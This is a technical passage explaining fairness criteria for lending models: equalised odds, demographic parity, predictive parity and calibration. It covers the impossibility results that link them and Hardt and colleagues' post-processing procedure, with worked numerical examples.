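Hardt and colleagues chose the distribution of wealth in Scenario II to match the distribution of the combined score in Scenario I exactly. In both scenarios, the most accurate score follows a bell curve centred on A + Y for each combination of group and outcome. An auditor would therefore calculate the same error rates in both. With a threshold of zero, they are:

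| | High-repayment group | Low-repayment group |
|---|---|---|
| TPR, most accurate score | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| FPR, most accurate score | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| TPR, equalised-odds score | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| FPR, equalised-odds score | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The most accurate score gets 92% of decisions right and the equalised-odds score gets 84% right, again in both scenarios.

Any test that uses only predictions, outcomes and groups therefore gives the same result for profiling by ancestry as for judging by wealth. In both scenarios, the most accurate score violates equalised odds but satisfies calibration, which requires that people with the same score repay equally often in every group. Examining the features as well doesn't distinguish the scenarios, because X₃ = X₁ + X₂ and a data set with all three is compatible with either. The auditor has to know what the features mean or make assumptions about what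 causes what.

Hardt and colleagues conclude that violating their criteria does not prove a classifier unfair, nor does satisfying them prove it fair. They recommend the criteria for finding problems that experts in the field should investigate. Their proposal to enforce the criteria automatically does not fit well with this conclusion, because the correction is the same in both scenarios. In Scenario I it removes the effect of ancestry. In Scenario II it compensates one group for having less wealth. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that this is a sort of affirmative action, and it needs a separate justification.

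### Infra-marginality

Corbett-Davies and Goel's main objection is that error rates can differ between groups even when a lender treats everyone with the same risk in the same way. Suppose a lender's score sorts applicants into two levels and is calibrated within groups, so that in both groups the share who repay at each level equals the stated probability. As in the two-group portfolio, 80% of group A and 50% of group B repay, but the lender now has this score instead of the yes/no model.

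| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 90% chance of repaying | 800 | 200 |
| of whom repay | 720 | 180 |
| Applicants with a 40% chance of repaying | 200 | 800 |
| of whom repay | 80 | 320 |
| TPR with a threshold of 80% | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| FPR with a threshold of 80% | 0.40 | 0.04 |

In both groups, the lender approves everyone with a 90% chance of repaying and refuses everyone with a 40% chance. But people who would repay are two and a half times as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B, because most of group A's repayers are among those with a 90% chance and most of group B's are among those with a 40% chance. To raise group B's TPR to 0.90, the lender would have to approve 675 people with a 40% chance of repaying, while still refusing people in group A with the same chance.

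If a lender held one group to a higher standard, the difference would show among the applicants who only just qualify. True and false positive rates also count applicants far from that margin, so they reflect how risk is distributed within each group as well as the lender's threshold. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

The expanded 2023 edition of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, gives an example from medicine. If doctors screen everyone whose risk of diabetes is at least 1.5%, they screen 79% of Asian Americans who don't have the disease and 67% of white Americans who don't. Equalising these rates would mean screening some people at lower risk while passing over others at higher risk. The paper also proves that, for almost every set of risk distributions, the policy with the best total outcome violates both demographic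 parity and equal false positive rates. "Almost every" here means roughly that the exceptions are coincidences that a tiny change in the distributions would remove. Swapping the labels for repayment and default gives the same result for equal opportunity. The theorem assumes that a given outcome has the same value for everyone and that the decision-maker can act on every case that merits it.

A gap in error rates can also arise because the lender has poorer information about one group. Suppose 65% of people repay in each of two groups. In the first group, the lender can split applicants into two halves, one with a 90% chance of repaying and the other with a 40% chance. In the second, people have thin credit files, and the lender can only assign everyone a 65% chance. The scores are calibrated in both groups. With a threshold of 80%, the lender approves 69% of repayers in the group with good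 records and nobody in the group with thin files. Hardt and colleagues want to penalise this kind of neglect, which a single threshold on a calibrated score permits.

Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that calibration is not enough. A bank could estimate risk from postcodes alone, ignore income and credit history, and refuse creditworthy black applicants who live in high-risk areas. Its scores would still be calibrated if black and white residents of each area defaulted equally often. They argue that lenders should use the most accurate estimates they can make, and suggest the area under the ROC curve as a better, though imperfect, check on the quality of information. An unequal TPR is therefore a reason to check whether a group's data are poor, but isn't enough to establish whether they are.

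Such gaps are hard to interpret. Boddupalli (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Calibration*, trained models on 1.34 million loans from LendingClub, an online lender. Calibration was nearly identical across income bands, but the model flagged 73% of defaulters earning under $50,000 and only 56% of those earning over $100,000. If a lender refused everyone flagged, the FPR would be 27% for the low earners and 44% for the high earners. Boddupalli treats the gap as serious misclassification that calibration hides, but infra-marginality suggests a more innocent explanation. If high earners default less often, an accurate model will give most of them low risk estimates, including many who later default. Removing income from the model narrowed the gap from 17 points to 7, and removing the interest rate as well narrowed it to under 4. Boddupalli sees this as tracing the sources of bias, but removing useful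 predictors can narrow a gap for the same reason that degraded predictions did in Broward County.

Philosophers have debated whether a fair predictor must have equal error rates. *People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) describes an example by Brian Hedden in which each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and the predictor reads the label. This seems perfectly fair. But if the labels are near 0 or 1 in one room and near 0.5 in another, the predictor fails all of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers except calibration.

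Viganò and colleagues reply that a coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas a prediction about a person usually comes from data about other people. They argue that people have a claim to be treated as individuals, and that using other people's records may therefore require extra safeguards, possibly including equal error rates. This reply shows that Hedden's example doesn't settle the question for lending, but not that equal error rates are necessary. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) concludes that calibration and equal error rates may each be required in some cases and not in others. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that unequal false positive rates can matter indirectly but are not themselves a measure of unfairness.

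The case for a single threshold also relies on a calibrated score meaning the same thing for everyone. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) disputes this, because each person belongs to many groups at once. For example, a score of 40% could be accurate on average for both black and white applicants but too low for self-employed applicants of either race. Two people with the same score would then have different risks, and a single threshold would not treat equal risks equally.

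### When recorded defaults are biased

Equalised odds treats the recorded outcome as the standard for who deserved a loan. Two of the conference reviewers objected, and one called the assumption of unbiased outcomes a major flaw. Hardt and colleagues accept that outcomes may be biased and advise choosing a reliable one. They add that all supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) also depends on reliable outcomes. That is true, but a lender that enforces equalised odds using biased outcomes also claims to have made its model fair.

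The damage from biased records depends on whose records are wrong. Suppose 600 people in group B would repay a loan on ordinary terms, but the records wrongly show 100 of them as defaulters. If the lender approves 320 of the 500 repayers with correct records, an auditor will measure a TPR of 0.64. If the wrong records belong mostly to people the model refuses, so that the lender approves only 4 of those 100, the true TPR is 324/600, or 0.54. If group A's records are correct, a lender that equalised the measured rates would leave a gap of ten percentage points between the true rates.

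If the errors fall on repayers at random, the lender approves 64 of the 100, and the measured TPR of 0.64 is correct. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, use this fact to show that equal opportunity can make a model more accurate. In one of their examples, two thirds of the people in group B whom the best possible classifier would approve are positive. If two thirds of all positives in group B are missing from the training data, only 40% of the remaining people whom that classifier would approve are positive, so a model trained to minimise errors would refuse everyone in group B. The best classifier still has equal measured true positive rates, because the remaining positives are a random sample. Requiring equal opportunity during training prevents the model from refusing the whole group and, under certain conditions, recovers the best classifier.

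Equalised odds does this less reliably. When repayers are mislabelled as defaulters at random, those the lender rightly approved count as false positives. In the example of 600 repayers, the lender approves 16 of the 400 real defaulters, a true FPR of 0.04, and 64 of the 100 mislabelled repayers. The measured FPR is 80/500, or 0.16, so even the best classifier would appear to break the rule.

Blum and Stangl's result requires equal true repayment rates in the two groups, labels that are not too noisy, and a large enough unaffected group. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) explains part of why recovery works. Bias of this kind preserves the ranking of people within each group, so the best classifier under equal opportunity still amounts to a threshold on each group's true probabilities. In lending, it isn't safe to assume that true rates are equal or that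 label errors are random. Repayment rates usually differ between groups, and the borrowers whom earlier lenders overcharged are not a random sample of those who would have repaid. The result is a good reason to consider equal opportunity when there is independent evidence that true rates are equal and errors are random, but it doesn't show that equal opportunity corrects for biased credit records in general.

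### People who would default

Equal opportunity does not limit how many eventual defaulters a lender approves. Hardt and colleagues chose to leave the FPR free because this lets a lender keep more of its accuracy. Suppose the lender in the two-group portfolio raised group B's TPR from 0.64 to 0.84 by approving refused applicants at random. This would satisfy equal opportunity exactly, but the lender would make about 367 extra loans, and borrowers would default on about 267 of them. Group B's FPR would rise from 0.04 to 0.57, more than twice group A's.

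Whether this favours group B depends on whether a loan helps or harms someone who can't repay it. One conference reviewer objected that equal opportunity lets would-be defaulters in one group get loans more easily than those in another. This objection assumes that a loan benefits someone who will default. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that borrowers who default also pay fees and penalties, and that foreclosures can lower the value of neighbouring homes. If these costs outweigh the benefits, the extra approvals harm the group that the criterion is supposed to help.

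Equalised odds prevents such a gap, but a lender can satisfy it by making more bad loans to the group that had fewer. In the original portfolio, the lender would raise group B's false positive rate from 0.04 towards group A's 0.24. The reviewer who worried about the hardest group found this odd and suggested limiting the rate instead of equalising it. A limit would protect borrowers in every group from careless lending without requiring more bad loans to any of them.

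Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer a single threshold for all groups, set where a loan's benefits equal its costs. They argue that if most of these fall within the borrower's own community, raising or lowering a group's threshold leaves that group worse off. But they acknowledge that a bank's most profitable threshold may not be the best one for society, and that different standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. Their argument therefore supports using one threshold for everyone, but not necessarily the one a lender already uses.

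## Why the criteria cannot all hold at once

Demographic parity and equalised odds conflict whenever two groups repay at different rates, and the proof takes two lines. The people a lender approves in a group are some of its repayers and some of its defaulters. If p is the group's repayment rate,

approval rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

Under equalised odds, both groups have the same TPR and FPR, so subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's leaves

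difference in approval rates = (p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR).

Demographic parity requires this difference to be zero. If the repayment rates differ, TPR must equal FPR, so a person who would default is as likely to get a loan as a person who would repay. Approving applicants by lottery meets that condition, and so does refusing everyone. In the two-group portfolio, a lottery would lose 0.75 per loan on average, so a lender that must satisfy both criteria would do best to stop lending.

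*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* shows the same result graphically. All the (FPR, TPR) pairs that give a group a fixed approval rate q lie on a straight line with slope −(1 − p)/p, where p is the group's repayment rate. The slope is −0.25 for group A and −1 for group B, so the two lines cross only at (q, q), on the diagonal where a score has no predictive value. The paper keeps the usual assumptions of a yes/no outcome and reliable records, although a lender has such records only for the people it approved. It recommends comparing repayment rates before interpreting unequal approval rates, which can arise even when error rates are identical.

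Under equalised odds, the gap in approval rates is smaller than the gap in repayment rates but never zero, because TPR − FPR lies between 0 and 1 for any model that is useful but imperfect. McNamara (2019) proved this in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* and called the result partially equalised outcomes. In the earlier example, with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups, the 30-point gap in repayment became an 18-point gap in approvals. A lender that adopts equalised odds therefore moves part of the way towards demographic parity, intentionally or not, and moves further if its model is poor.

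### Predictive parity

Predictive parity, an alternative to both criteria, requires that the same share of approved applicants repay in every group. This share is called precision or positive predictive value (PPV).

The criterion became well known through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, a tool that satisfied predictive parity had to have unequal error rates.

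In lending terms, approved defaulters make up a share (1 − p) × FPR of a group, and approved repayers make up p × TPR. Dividing the first by the second gives the ratio of defaulters to repayers among approved applicants, which is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

It holds in both groups of the two-group portfolio:

| | Group A | Group B |
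|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 4 | 1 |
| PPV | 672/720 = 93.3% | 320/340 = 94.1% |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 48/672 = 1/14 | 20/320 = 1/16 |
| TPR | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| FPR, the product of p/(1 − p), (1 − PPV)/PPV and TPR | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The lender comes within one percentage point of predictive parity but misses equalised odds by 20 points on each error rate. Even if PPV and TPR were exactly equal across the groups, group A's FPR would have to be four times group B's, because p/(1 − p) is four times as large in group A. The lender can meet both criteria only by approving no defaulters, which requires certainty that everyone it approves will repay. PPV is then 100% and FPR is zero in both groups, and the lender can equalise TPR at any level above zero.

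A lender that can't have equal PPV, TPR and FPR has to choose which to give up. To equalise false positive rates while keeping PPV roughly equal, the portfolio's lender could refuse group A applicants at random until that group's FPR fell to 0.04, but the group's TPR would fall from 0.84 to 0.14. Chouldechova found a similar loss in the COMPAS data, where equalising false positive rates at equal PPV would mean missing about 70% of the black defendants who reoffend.

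The lender sacrifices much less by giving up equal false positive rates. If it refuses about 171 of group A's approved applicants at random, TPR is 0.64 in both groups and PPV hardly differs between them, while FPR is 0.18 in group A and 0.04 in group B. So equal opportunity is compatible with predictive parity, and the conflict arises only when the lender must also equalise FPR.

The remaining option is to let PPV differ, which Chouldechova prefers in at least some cases because unequal error rates lead to harsher average penalties for one race among people who behaved the same way. In lending, however, unequal PPV can make one group's loans less profitable. With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups, 94% of approved applicants would repay in group A and 80% in group B. If a default loses four times what a repaid loan earns, group B's loans would only break even, and the lender would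 have a reason to charge that group more or seek fewer customers from it.

Demographic parity and predictive parity can hold together for a yes/no decision. In the portfolio, the most profitable rule that satisfies demographic parity approves 34% of each group. Of those approved, 93% in group A and 94% in group B repay. Of those refused, 73% in group A and 27% in group B would have repaid, but predictive parity only compares repayment among the people approved.

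### Calibration and the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues

Calibration within groups applies at every score, so it covers refused applicants as well as approved ones. It doesn't guarantee predictive parity, because the mix of scores above a threshold can differ between groups. The calibrated score from the previous section gives every applicant either a 90% or a 40% chance of repaying. With a threshold of 80%, PPV is 90% in both groups. With a threshold of 30%, the lender approves everyone, and PPV is 80% in group A and 50% in group B.

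Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a calibrated score can also meet two balance conditions only if perfect prediction is possible or the groups have equal repayment rates. The first condition is that people who would repay have the same average score in both groups. The second is that people who would default have the same average score in both groups. These conditions adapt equalised odds to scores.

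The proof needs only averages. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its repayment rate. Let x be the average score of defaulters and y the average score of repayers, both the same in each group because of balance. With the portfolio's repayment rates,

0.2x + 0.8y = 0.8 in group A, and 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 in group B.

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every defaulter scores 0 and every repayer scores 1. The two-level score is calibrated but imperfect, and repayers average 0.85 in group A and 0.58 in group B.

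When groups repay at equal rates, giving everyone the same score, equal to that rate, satisfies all three conditions, but there may be no useful score that does. In the earlier example of thin credit files, 65% of people repay in each group, but the lender can tell applicants apart in only one of them. Only a score of 65% for everybody meets all three conditions there, so the lender would have to discard what it knows about the group with good records.

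Relabelling the scores doesn't avoid the conflict either. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) replace calibration with a weaker condition called sufficiency, under which people with the same score repay at the same rate in every group, even if that rate doesn't match the score. When repayment rates differ between groups, no score satisfies both sufficiency and demographic parity at every threshold, and only a score that predicts repayment perfectly satisfies both sufficiency and equalised odds.

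Kleinberg and colleagues defend calibration because, without it, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. This argument is strong in lending, where a lender that sets interest rates by score would lose money on any group whose scores overstated its chance of repaying. Kleinberg and colleagues left open when calibration can hold alongside just one balance condition. A later post-processing method, calibrated equalised odds, is designed to achieve this compromise.

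### How close the criteria can come

These proofs concern exact equality, which no real portfolio achieves. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, but its bounds are loose. If each condition may be off by 1%, either the groups' repayment rates differ by at most about 10.5 percentage points or prediction is nearly perfect. If each may be off by 5%, the repayment rates can differ by almost 32 points, and the theorem rules out nothing in the two-group portfolio.

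Matsui Smola and Smola give a sharper limit for demographic parity and equalised odds. For a yes/no decision, in each group,

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (gap in approval rates + larger gap in error rates) / (gap in repayment rates).

The model in the portfolio has TPR − FPR = 0.60 in both groups, and repayment rates differ by 0.30, so the two gaps on the right must add up to at least 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18. They add up to 0.38 + 0.20 = 0.58, which is 0.40 above the minimum. The score determines how much of that excess a lender could remove. If a regulator allowed a gap of 0.05 on each criterion, TPR − FPR could be at most 0.33. If repayment rates differed by only 0.10, the same tolerances would not limit TPR − FPR.

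A lender can satisfy equalised odds exactly, but can then perform no better than the best rule that does so. Matsui Smola and Smola computed that rule on COMPAS and on two data sets about income. In every test, the group that was harder to predict got the highest true positive rate minus false positive rate that any threshold could give it, so the whole loss of performance fell on the other group. None of the three data sets covers loans.

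Two earlier papers also replace exact equality with a tolerance. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found that many models can have TPR, FPR and PPV that are equal across groups to within a small margin, even when the groups' base rates differ moderately. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, built a post-processing method that searches for the best rule that allows only small violations of demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity. It improved all three at once with little loss of performance.

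Requiring the criteria to hold only within a tolerance suits much of consumer lending, because groups' repayment rates can't be far apart when few people default. Suppose 4% of one group and 8% of another would default, and the lender has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both. It approves 77.6% of the first group and 75.2% of the second, with PPVs of 99.0% and 97.9% respectively. Equalised odds holds exactly, and the other two criteria hold to within three percentage points. When repayment rates are this close, the approval gap is nearly a weighted average of the two error-rate gaps, which may help to explain the correlation of 0.95 between demographic parity and equalised odds in experiments on consumer loan data.

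But a difference within a tolerance set in percentage points can still matter to a lender. In the same example, 1.0% of approved borrowers default in one group and 2.1% in the other. A lender that prices loans by expected loss would not regard the two groups as the same.

### Outcomes that are not fixed or not binary

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) does not assume that the outcome is yes or no. It constructs a case in which an imperfect prediction of a numerical outcome satisfies both calibration and balance even though the groups' average outcomes differ, and it identifies conditions under which the impossibility extends to numerical outcomes. A lender might predict a numerical outcome such as the share of a loan it will recover. But most credit scores predict default, which is a yes/no outcome, so the original theorem still applies to them.

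Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, drop the premise that base rates are fixed. In their model, people choose whether to comply with a requirement, knowing how an algorithm will classify them. Compliance has a private cost c, and a favourable decision is worth r, which they call the stakes. Complying raises a person's chance of a favourable decision from FPR to TPR, so people comply when

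c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR).

Whoever runs the algorithm can then equalise the error rates by adding randomness to the decisions, and after that adjust the stakes until both groups comply at the same rate. Penn and Patty prove that this is always possible in their model and that it satisfies both equalised odds and predictive parity. It also makes approval rates equal, so demographic parity holds too.

Equalising compliance may require different stakes for each group. In one example, compliance costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. Without incentives, 50% of the first group and 16% of the second comply. To bring both to 50%, a favourable decision must be worth nothing to the first group and 1/(TPR − FPR) to the second. Higher stakes for both groups can also equalise compliance, but the second group's must always be larger. Whenever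 compliance is costlier for one group across the whole distribution, equal stakes can't equalise compliance.

If the two cost distributions cross, equal stakes can equalise compliance. For example, if costs in the first group instead have a standard deviation of 2, a large enough reward, the same for both groups, brings compliance to 84% in each. If the distributions cross only at a negative cost, equalising compliance at equal stakes means penalising people who comply. In one such example, only 16% of each group complies.

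The model fits lending only in part. Penn and Patty assume that people act first and the algorithm classifies them afterwards, which they consider suitable for ongoing choices such as paying taxes but not for behaviour that can't respond to the rule. A lender decides before the borrower repays, so the borrower already has the money when repayment is due. The model better describes how people build a credit record, since paying bills now improves their chance of getting a loan later. But some people default because they lose a job or fall ill, and a larger reward would not change that. Unequal stakes would also mean offering one group larger or cheaper loans than another after the same decision, which would move the unequal treatment from the approval to the terms of the loan.

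## The 2016 procedure for enforcing equalised odds

A lender that chooses equalised odds can enforce it by post-processing its existing model with Hardt and colleagues' procedure. Penn and Patty describe this kind of post-processing as a standard tool for enforcing constraints on error rates, and Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, includes a version of the procedure.

### Derived predictors

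Hardt and colleagues call the corrected decision rule a derived predictor, meaning it depends only on the original model's output, the protected attribute and, if needed, a random draw. Two applicants from the same group with the same model output therefore have the same chance of approval, even if their incomes or credit histories differ.

To fit the rule, the lender needs the joint distribution of output, group and outcome, which is how often each combination of the three occurs. For a yes/no model and two groups, this is a table of eight counts. In the two-group portfolio, group A's four counts are the 672 repayers and 48 defaulters the model approves, and the 128 repayers and 152 defaulters it refuses. To apply the rule to a new application, the lender needs only the model's output and the applicant's group.

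Lenders may struggle to get either the counts or the protected attribute. Half of the counts concern people the model refuses, whose outcomes are normally unknown, and the protected attribute may be unavailable or legally off limits, as the Alan Turing Institute's *Equalised Odds Post-Processing* points out. Hardt and colleagues also assume that the lender knows the joint distribution exactly, while a real lender estimates it from a sample. If the portfolio were such a sample, group A's FPR of 0.24 would be estimated from only 200 defaulters, with a standard error of 0.03. Even if a rule equalised the groups' rates exactly on past data, they could easily differ by several percentage points among new applicants.

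### The error rates a yes/no model can reach

When the model only approves or refuses, a derived predictor has two numbers to set in each group. For group A, let a₁ be the probability of approving someone the model approves, and a₀ the probability of approving someone it refuses. The model approves 84% of group A's repayers and 24% of its defaulters, so the new rates are

TPR = 0.84a₁ + 0.16a₀ and FPR = 0.24a₁ + 0.76a₀.

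Setting each probability to 0 or 1 gives four rules. The probabilities b₁ and b₀ do the same for group B:

| Rule | (FPR, TPR) in group A | (FPR, TPR) in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Follow the model | (0.24, 0.84) | (0.04, 0.64) |
| Approve everyone | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Reverse the model | (0.76, 0.16) | (0.96, 0.36) |

On a plot of FPR against TPR, each group's four points are the corners of a parallelogram, and probabilities between 0 and 1 give the other points in it. Hardt and colleagues prove that derived predictors can achieve exactly the points in this region.

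Equalised odds puts both groups at the same point, so that point must lie in both groups' regions. In the portfolio, neither of the model's original points does. At group A's FPR of 0.24, the highest TPR the lender can reach in group B is 0.715, below group A's 0.84. At group B's FPR of 0.04, the highest TPR it can reach in group A is 0.14, far below group B's 0.64. The lender therefore has to change decisions in both groups.

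To find the best point in the overlap, the lender solves a linear program, a problem in which both the goal and the constraints are linear in the unknowns. Hardt and colleagues state it as minimising expected loss, which here is the same as maximising profit. The lender chooses a₁, a₀, b₁ and b₀, each between 0 and 1, to maximise

480a₁ − 480a₀ + 240b₁ − 1,740b₀

subject to

0.84a₁ + 0.16a₀ = 0.64b₁ + 0.36b₀ (equal TPR),

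0.24a₁ + 0.76a₀ = 0.04b₁ + 0.96b₀ (equal FPR).

Each number in the first line is the profit from approving everyone in one category. For example, the lender would lose 1,740 if it approved all 660 people in group B whom the model refuses, since 180 would repay and 480 would default.

### Solving the two-group example

A linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner of the region it allows. The overlap has corners at (0, 0), (0.2, 0.7), (1, 1) and (0.8, 0.3). The second is where the edge of group A's region from (0, 0) to (0.24, 0.84) crosses the edge of group B's region from (0.04, 0.64) to (1, 1). If both groups have the same rates, profit is 1,300 × TPR − 2,800 × FPR, because the portfolio has 1,300 repayers and 700 defaulters, who would each cost 4. Profit at the four corners is 0, 350, −1,500 and −1,850, so the best common point is an FPR of 0.2 and a TPR of 0.7.

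To satisfy equalised odds, the lender keeps all of the model's refusals in group A and a random five sixths of its approvals (a₁ = 5/6, a₀ = 0). In group B, it keeps all of the model's approvals and also approves a random sixth of the people the model refuses (b₁ = 1, b₀ = 1/6).

Equal opportunity drops the constraint on false positive rates. The lender then leaves group B alone and lowers group A's TPR to 0.64 by keeping 0.64/0.84, or 16/21, of the model's approvals there. The table gives averages over the random draws:

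| | Original model | Equalised odds | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR, group A | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| TPR, group B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| FPR, group A | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| FPR, group B | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Approved, group A | 720 | 600 | 549 |
| of whom default | 48 | 40 | 37 |
| Approved, group B | 340 | 450 | 340 |
| of whom default | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 81.2% | 73.5% | 73.8% |
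| Profit, group A | 480 | 400 | 366 |
| Profit, group B | 240 | −50 | 240 |
| Total profit | 720 | 350 | 606 |

Equalised odds costs the lender 370, of which 290 comes from the 110 extra loans in group B, 80 of which default. Equal opportunity costs only 114 because it requires no new bad loans, but nobody in group B gains a loan either. The two have almost the same accuracy because refusing someone who would repay lowers accuracy as much as lending to someone who defaults.

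The lender also earns less here under equalised odds than under demographic parity, where it could still make 467. Hardt and colleagues found the opposite on FICO scores. The results differ partly because the portfolio's model gives only a yes or no, so the lender can't tell which of the people refused in group B are most likely to repay. With a score, it could approve those just below the threshold instead of a random sixth of those refused.

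Unlike the best rule under demographic parity, the equalised odds solution hardly depends on what a default costs. The same corner is best whenever a default costs between about 0.7 and 6.5 times what a repaid loan earns, a range that includes both Hardt and colleagues' ratio of 4.6 and Kozodoi and colleagues' ratio of just over 1. That corner also maximises accuracy. Above 6.5, a lender bound by equalised odds would do best to refuse everyone. At a ratio of 7, the original model would still earn 516, but every equalised odds rule that made loans would lose money.

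### Group thresholds for a score

If the classifier outputs a score, the lender can set a separate threshold for each group and so choose a point on each group's ROC curve. Equalised odds requires the same point for every group, so a single threshold per group is enough only where the curves meet. Often they meet only at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and with more than two groups, the curves are unlikely to all cross at one useful point.

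Random draws let the lender reach points below a curve. Assigning each applicant one of two thresholds at random gives error rates on the straight line between those thresholds' points on the curve. All such mixtures fill the curve's convex hull, which is the area between the diagonal and the curve, with any dents bridged by straight lines. The lender can use any point that lies in every group's hull. The best of these points lie along the top edge of the overlap. At each FPR, this edge is as high as the lowest group's hull, so the lender can do no better in any group than in the one where its score predicts worst. Hardt and colleagues call this edge the pointwise minimum of the curves, and it works as the ROC curve of all equalised odds rules.

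The score introduced earlier, for 100 repayers and 100 defaulters, shows how the mixture works. Its thresholds of 700, 650 and 600 give the points (0.05, 0.50), (0.20, 0.80) and (0.50, 0.95). Suppose these 200 people form one group, and that the score predicts less well in a second group, whose curve passes through (0.20, 0.65). To match that point, the lender can treat the first group as follows:

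- It approves everyone above 700, which is 50 repayers and 5 defaulters.
- It approves a random third of the people between 600 and 700, which is 15 of 45 repayers and 15 of 45 defaulters.
- It refuses everyone else.

The total is 65 repayers and 20 defaulters, as required. A single threshold of 650 would have approved the same number of defaulters and 15 more repayers. Fairlearn's documentation warns that the procedure lowers performance for the better-off group without helping the other, which philosophers call levelling down.

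Equal opportunity usually needs no random draw. It fixes only the TPR, and a continuous curve passes through every TPR from 0 to 1, so each group has a threshold that gives the required value. Each group's expected loss is a convex function of its TPR, so it has a single valley. The lender can therefore use ternary search to find the common TPR with the lowest expected loss, repeatedly comparing two trial values and discarding the part of the range beyond the worse one. The same kind of search finds the best point for equalised odds.

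Real scores come in steps, however, so the target TPR may fall between the rates that two neighbouring thresholds give. Fairlearn's example predicts hospital readmission and equalises TPRs between men and women. Its fitted rule flags every woman who scores above 0.110 and a random 37% of those between 0.096 and 0.110. The portfolio's yes/no model has the coarsest steps possible, and its equal opportunity rule needs a random draw for everyone the model approves in group A.

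### When equalised odds is attainable

Hardt and colleagues observed that a lender might need random draws. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, worked out when a lender can do without them. A deterministic rule, which always gives the same answer to the same application, satisfies equalised odds only if it approves the same share of repayers in every group and the same share of defaulters in every group. Tang and Zhang consider this very restrictive, because a rule chosen for accuracy would meet it only by coincidence. In the portfolio, the deterministic derived predictors are the four corners of each group's region, and the groups share only two corners, refusing everyone and approving everyone.

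A lender with a finely graded score could meet the condition artificially, for example by approving only applicants at every third point between 600 and 700, so that someone with 651 got a loan and someone with 652 did not. This rule is deterministic, but it is little better than drawing lots.

Tang and Zhang prove that, if random draws are allowed, a useful model for yes/no outcomes always yields a useful equalised odds rule, provided the model is informative in every group. If it approves a group's repayers and defaulters at the same rate, that group's region shrinks to the diagonal, and the lender can satisfy equalised odds only by ignoring what it knows about applicants in other groups. This happens in the earlier example of thin credit files, where the lender gave everyone in one group a 65% chance of repaying. When Tang and Zhang compared several methods on real data, the 2016 procedure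 violated equalised odds least but did not make the fewest errors.

Even a rule that takes account of the score may be no more accurate than a blanket policy. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, prove that for some populations no equal opportunity rule is more accurate than treating everyone the same. One of their examples, restated as 800 loan applicants, has four types of people:

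| | Applicants | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| First group, type 1 | 300 | 45% |
| First group, type 2 | 100 | 75% |
| Second group, type 1 | 200 | 75% |
| Second group, type 2 | 200 | 80% |

Approving everyone is correct 65% of the time. Refusing only the 300 people with a 45% chance of repaying raises this to 68.75%, but lowers the first group's TPR to 0.36. To match that, the lender would have to refuse people in the second group who have at least a 75% chance, and the errors this causes outweigh the gain. Under equal opportunity, the most accurate policy is to approve everyone.

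The example depends on treating the two kinds of mistake as equally costly. If a default loses twice what a repaid loan earns, approving all 800 people loses 40, while the best equal opportunity rule earns about 80. That rule approves the 100 better applicants in the first group and about 138 of the best in the second. Lenders usually care more about defaults, so the impossibility matters less to them than it first appears.

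### Two optimality results

Hardt and colleagues also found that how much a lender loses by correcting its decisions afterwards, instead of building a new model, depends on how close the original score is to the Bayes-optimal score, R*. R* is the true probability of repayment given everything the lender knows about an applicant, including their group.

If the lender has R*, then for any costs of the two mistakes, some rule derived from R* and the protected attribute is at least as good as every other rule that satisfies equalised odds, including rules that use all of the applicant's features. The same holds for equal opportunity and for any other criterion that depends only on decisions, outcomes and groups.

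The proof replaces a rule that uses applicants' features with one that selects at random among applicants who have the same score and group. Suppose the best rule approves 70% of the group A applicants who have an 85% chance of repaying, and picks those with the longest credit histories. A derived predictor cannot use credit histories, but it can approve 70% of the same applicants at random. They all have an 85% chance of repaying whatever their history, so just as many of the approved applicants repay. Doing this at every score in every group produces a derived predictor with the same TPR, FPR and losses as the original rule. "Optimal" here therefore refers only to totals for each group, so picking applicants by credit history and picking them at random count as equally good.

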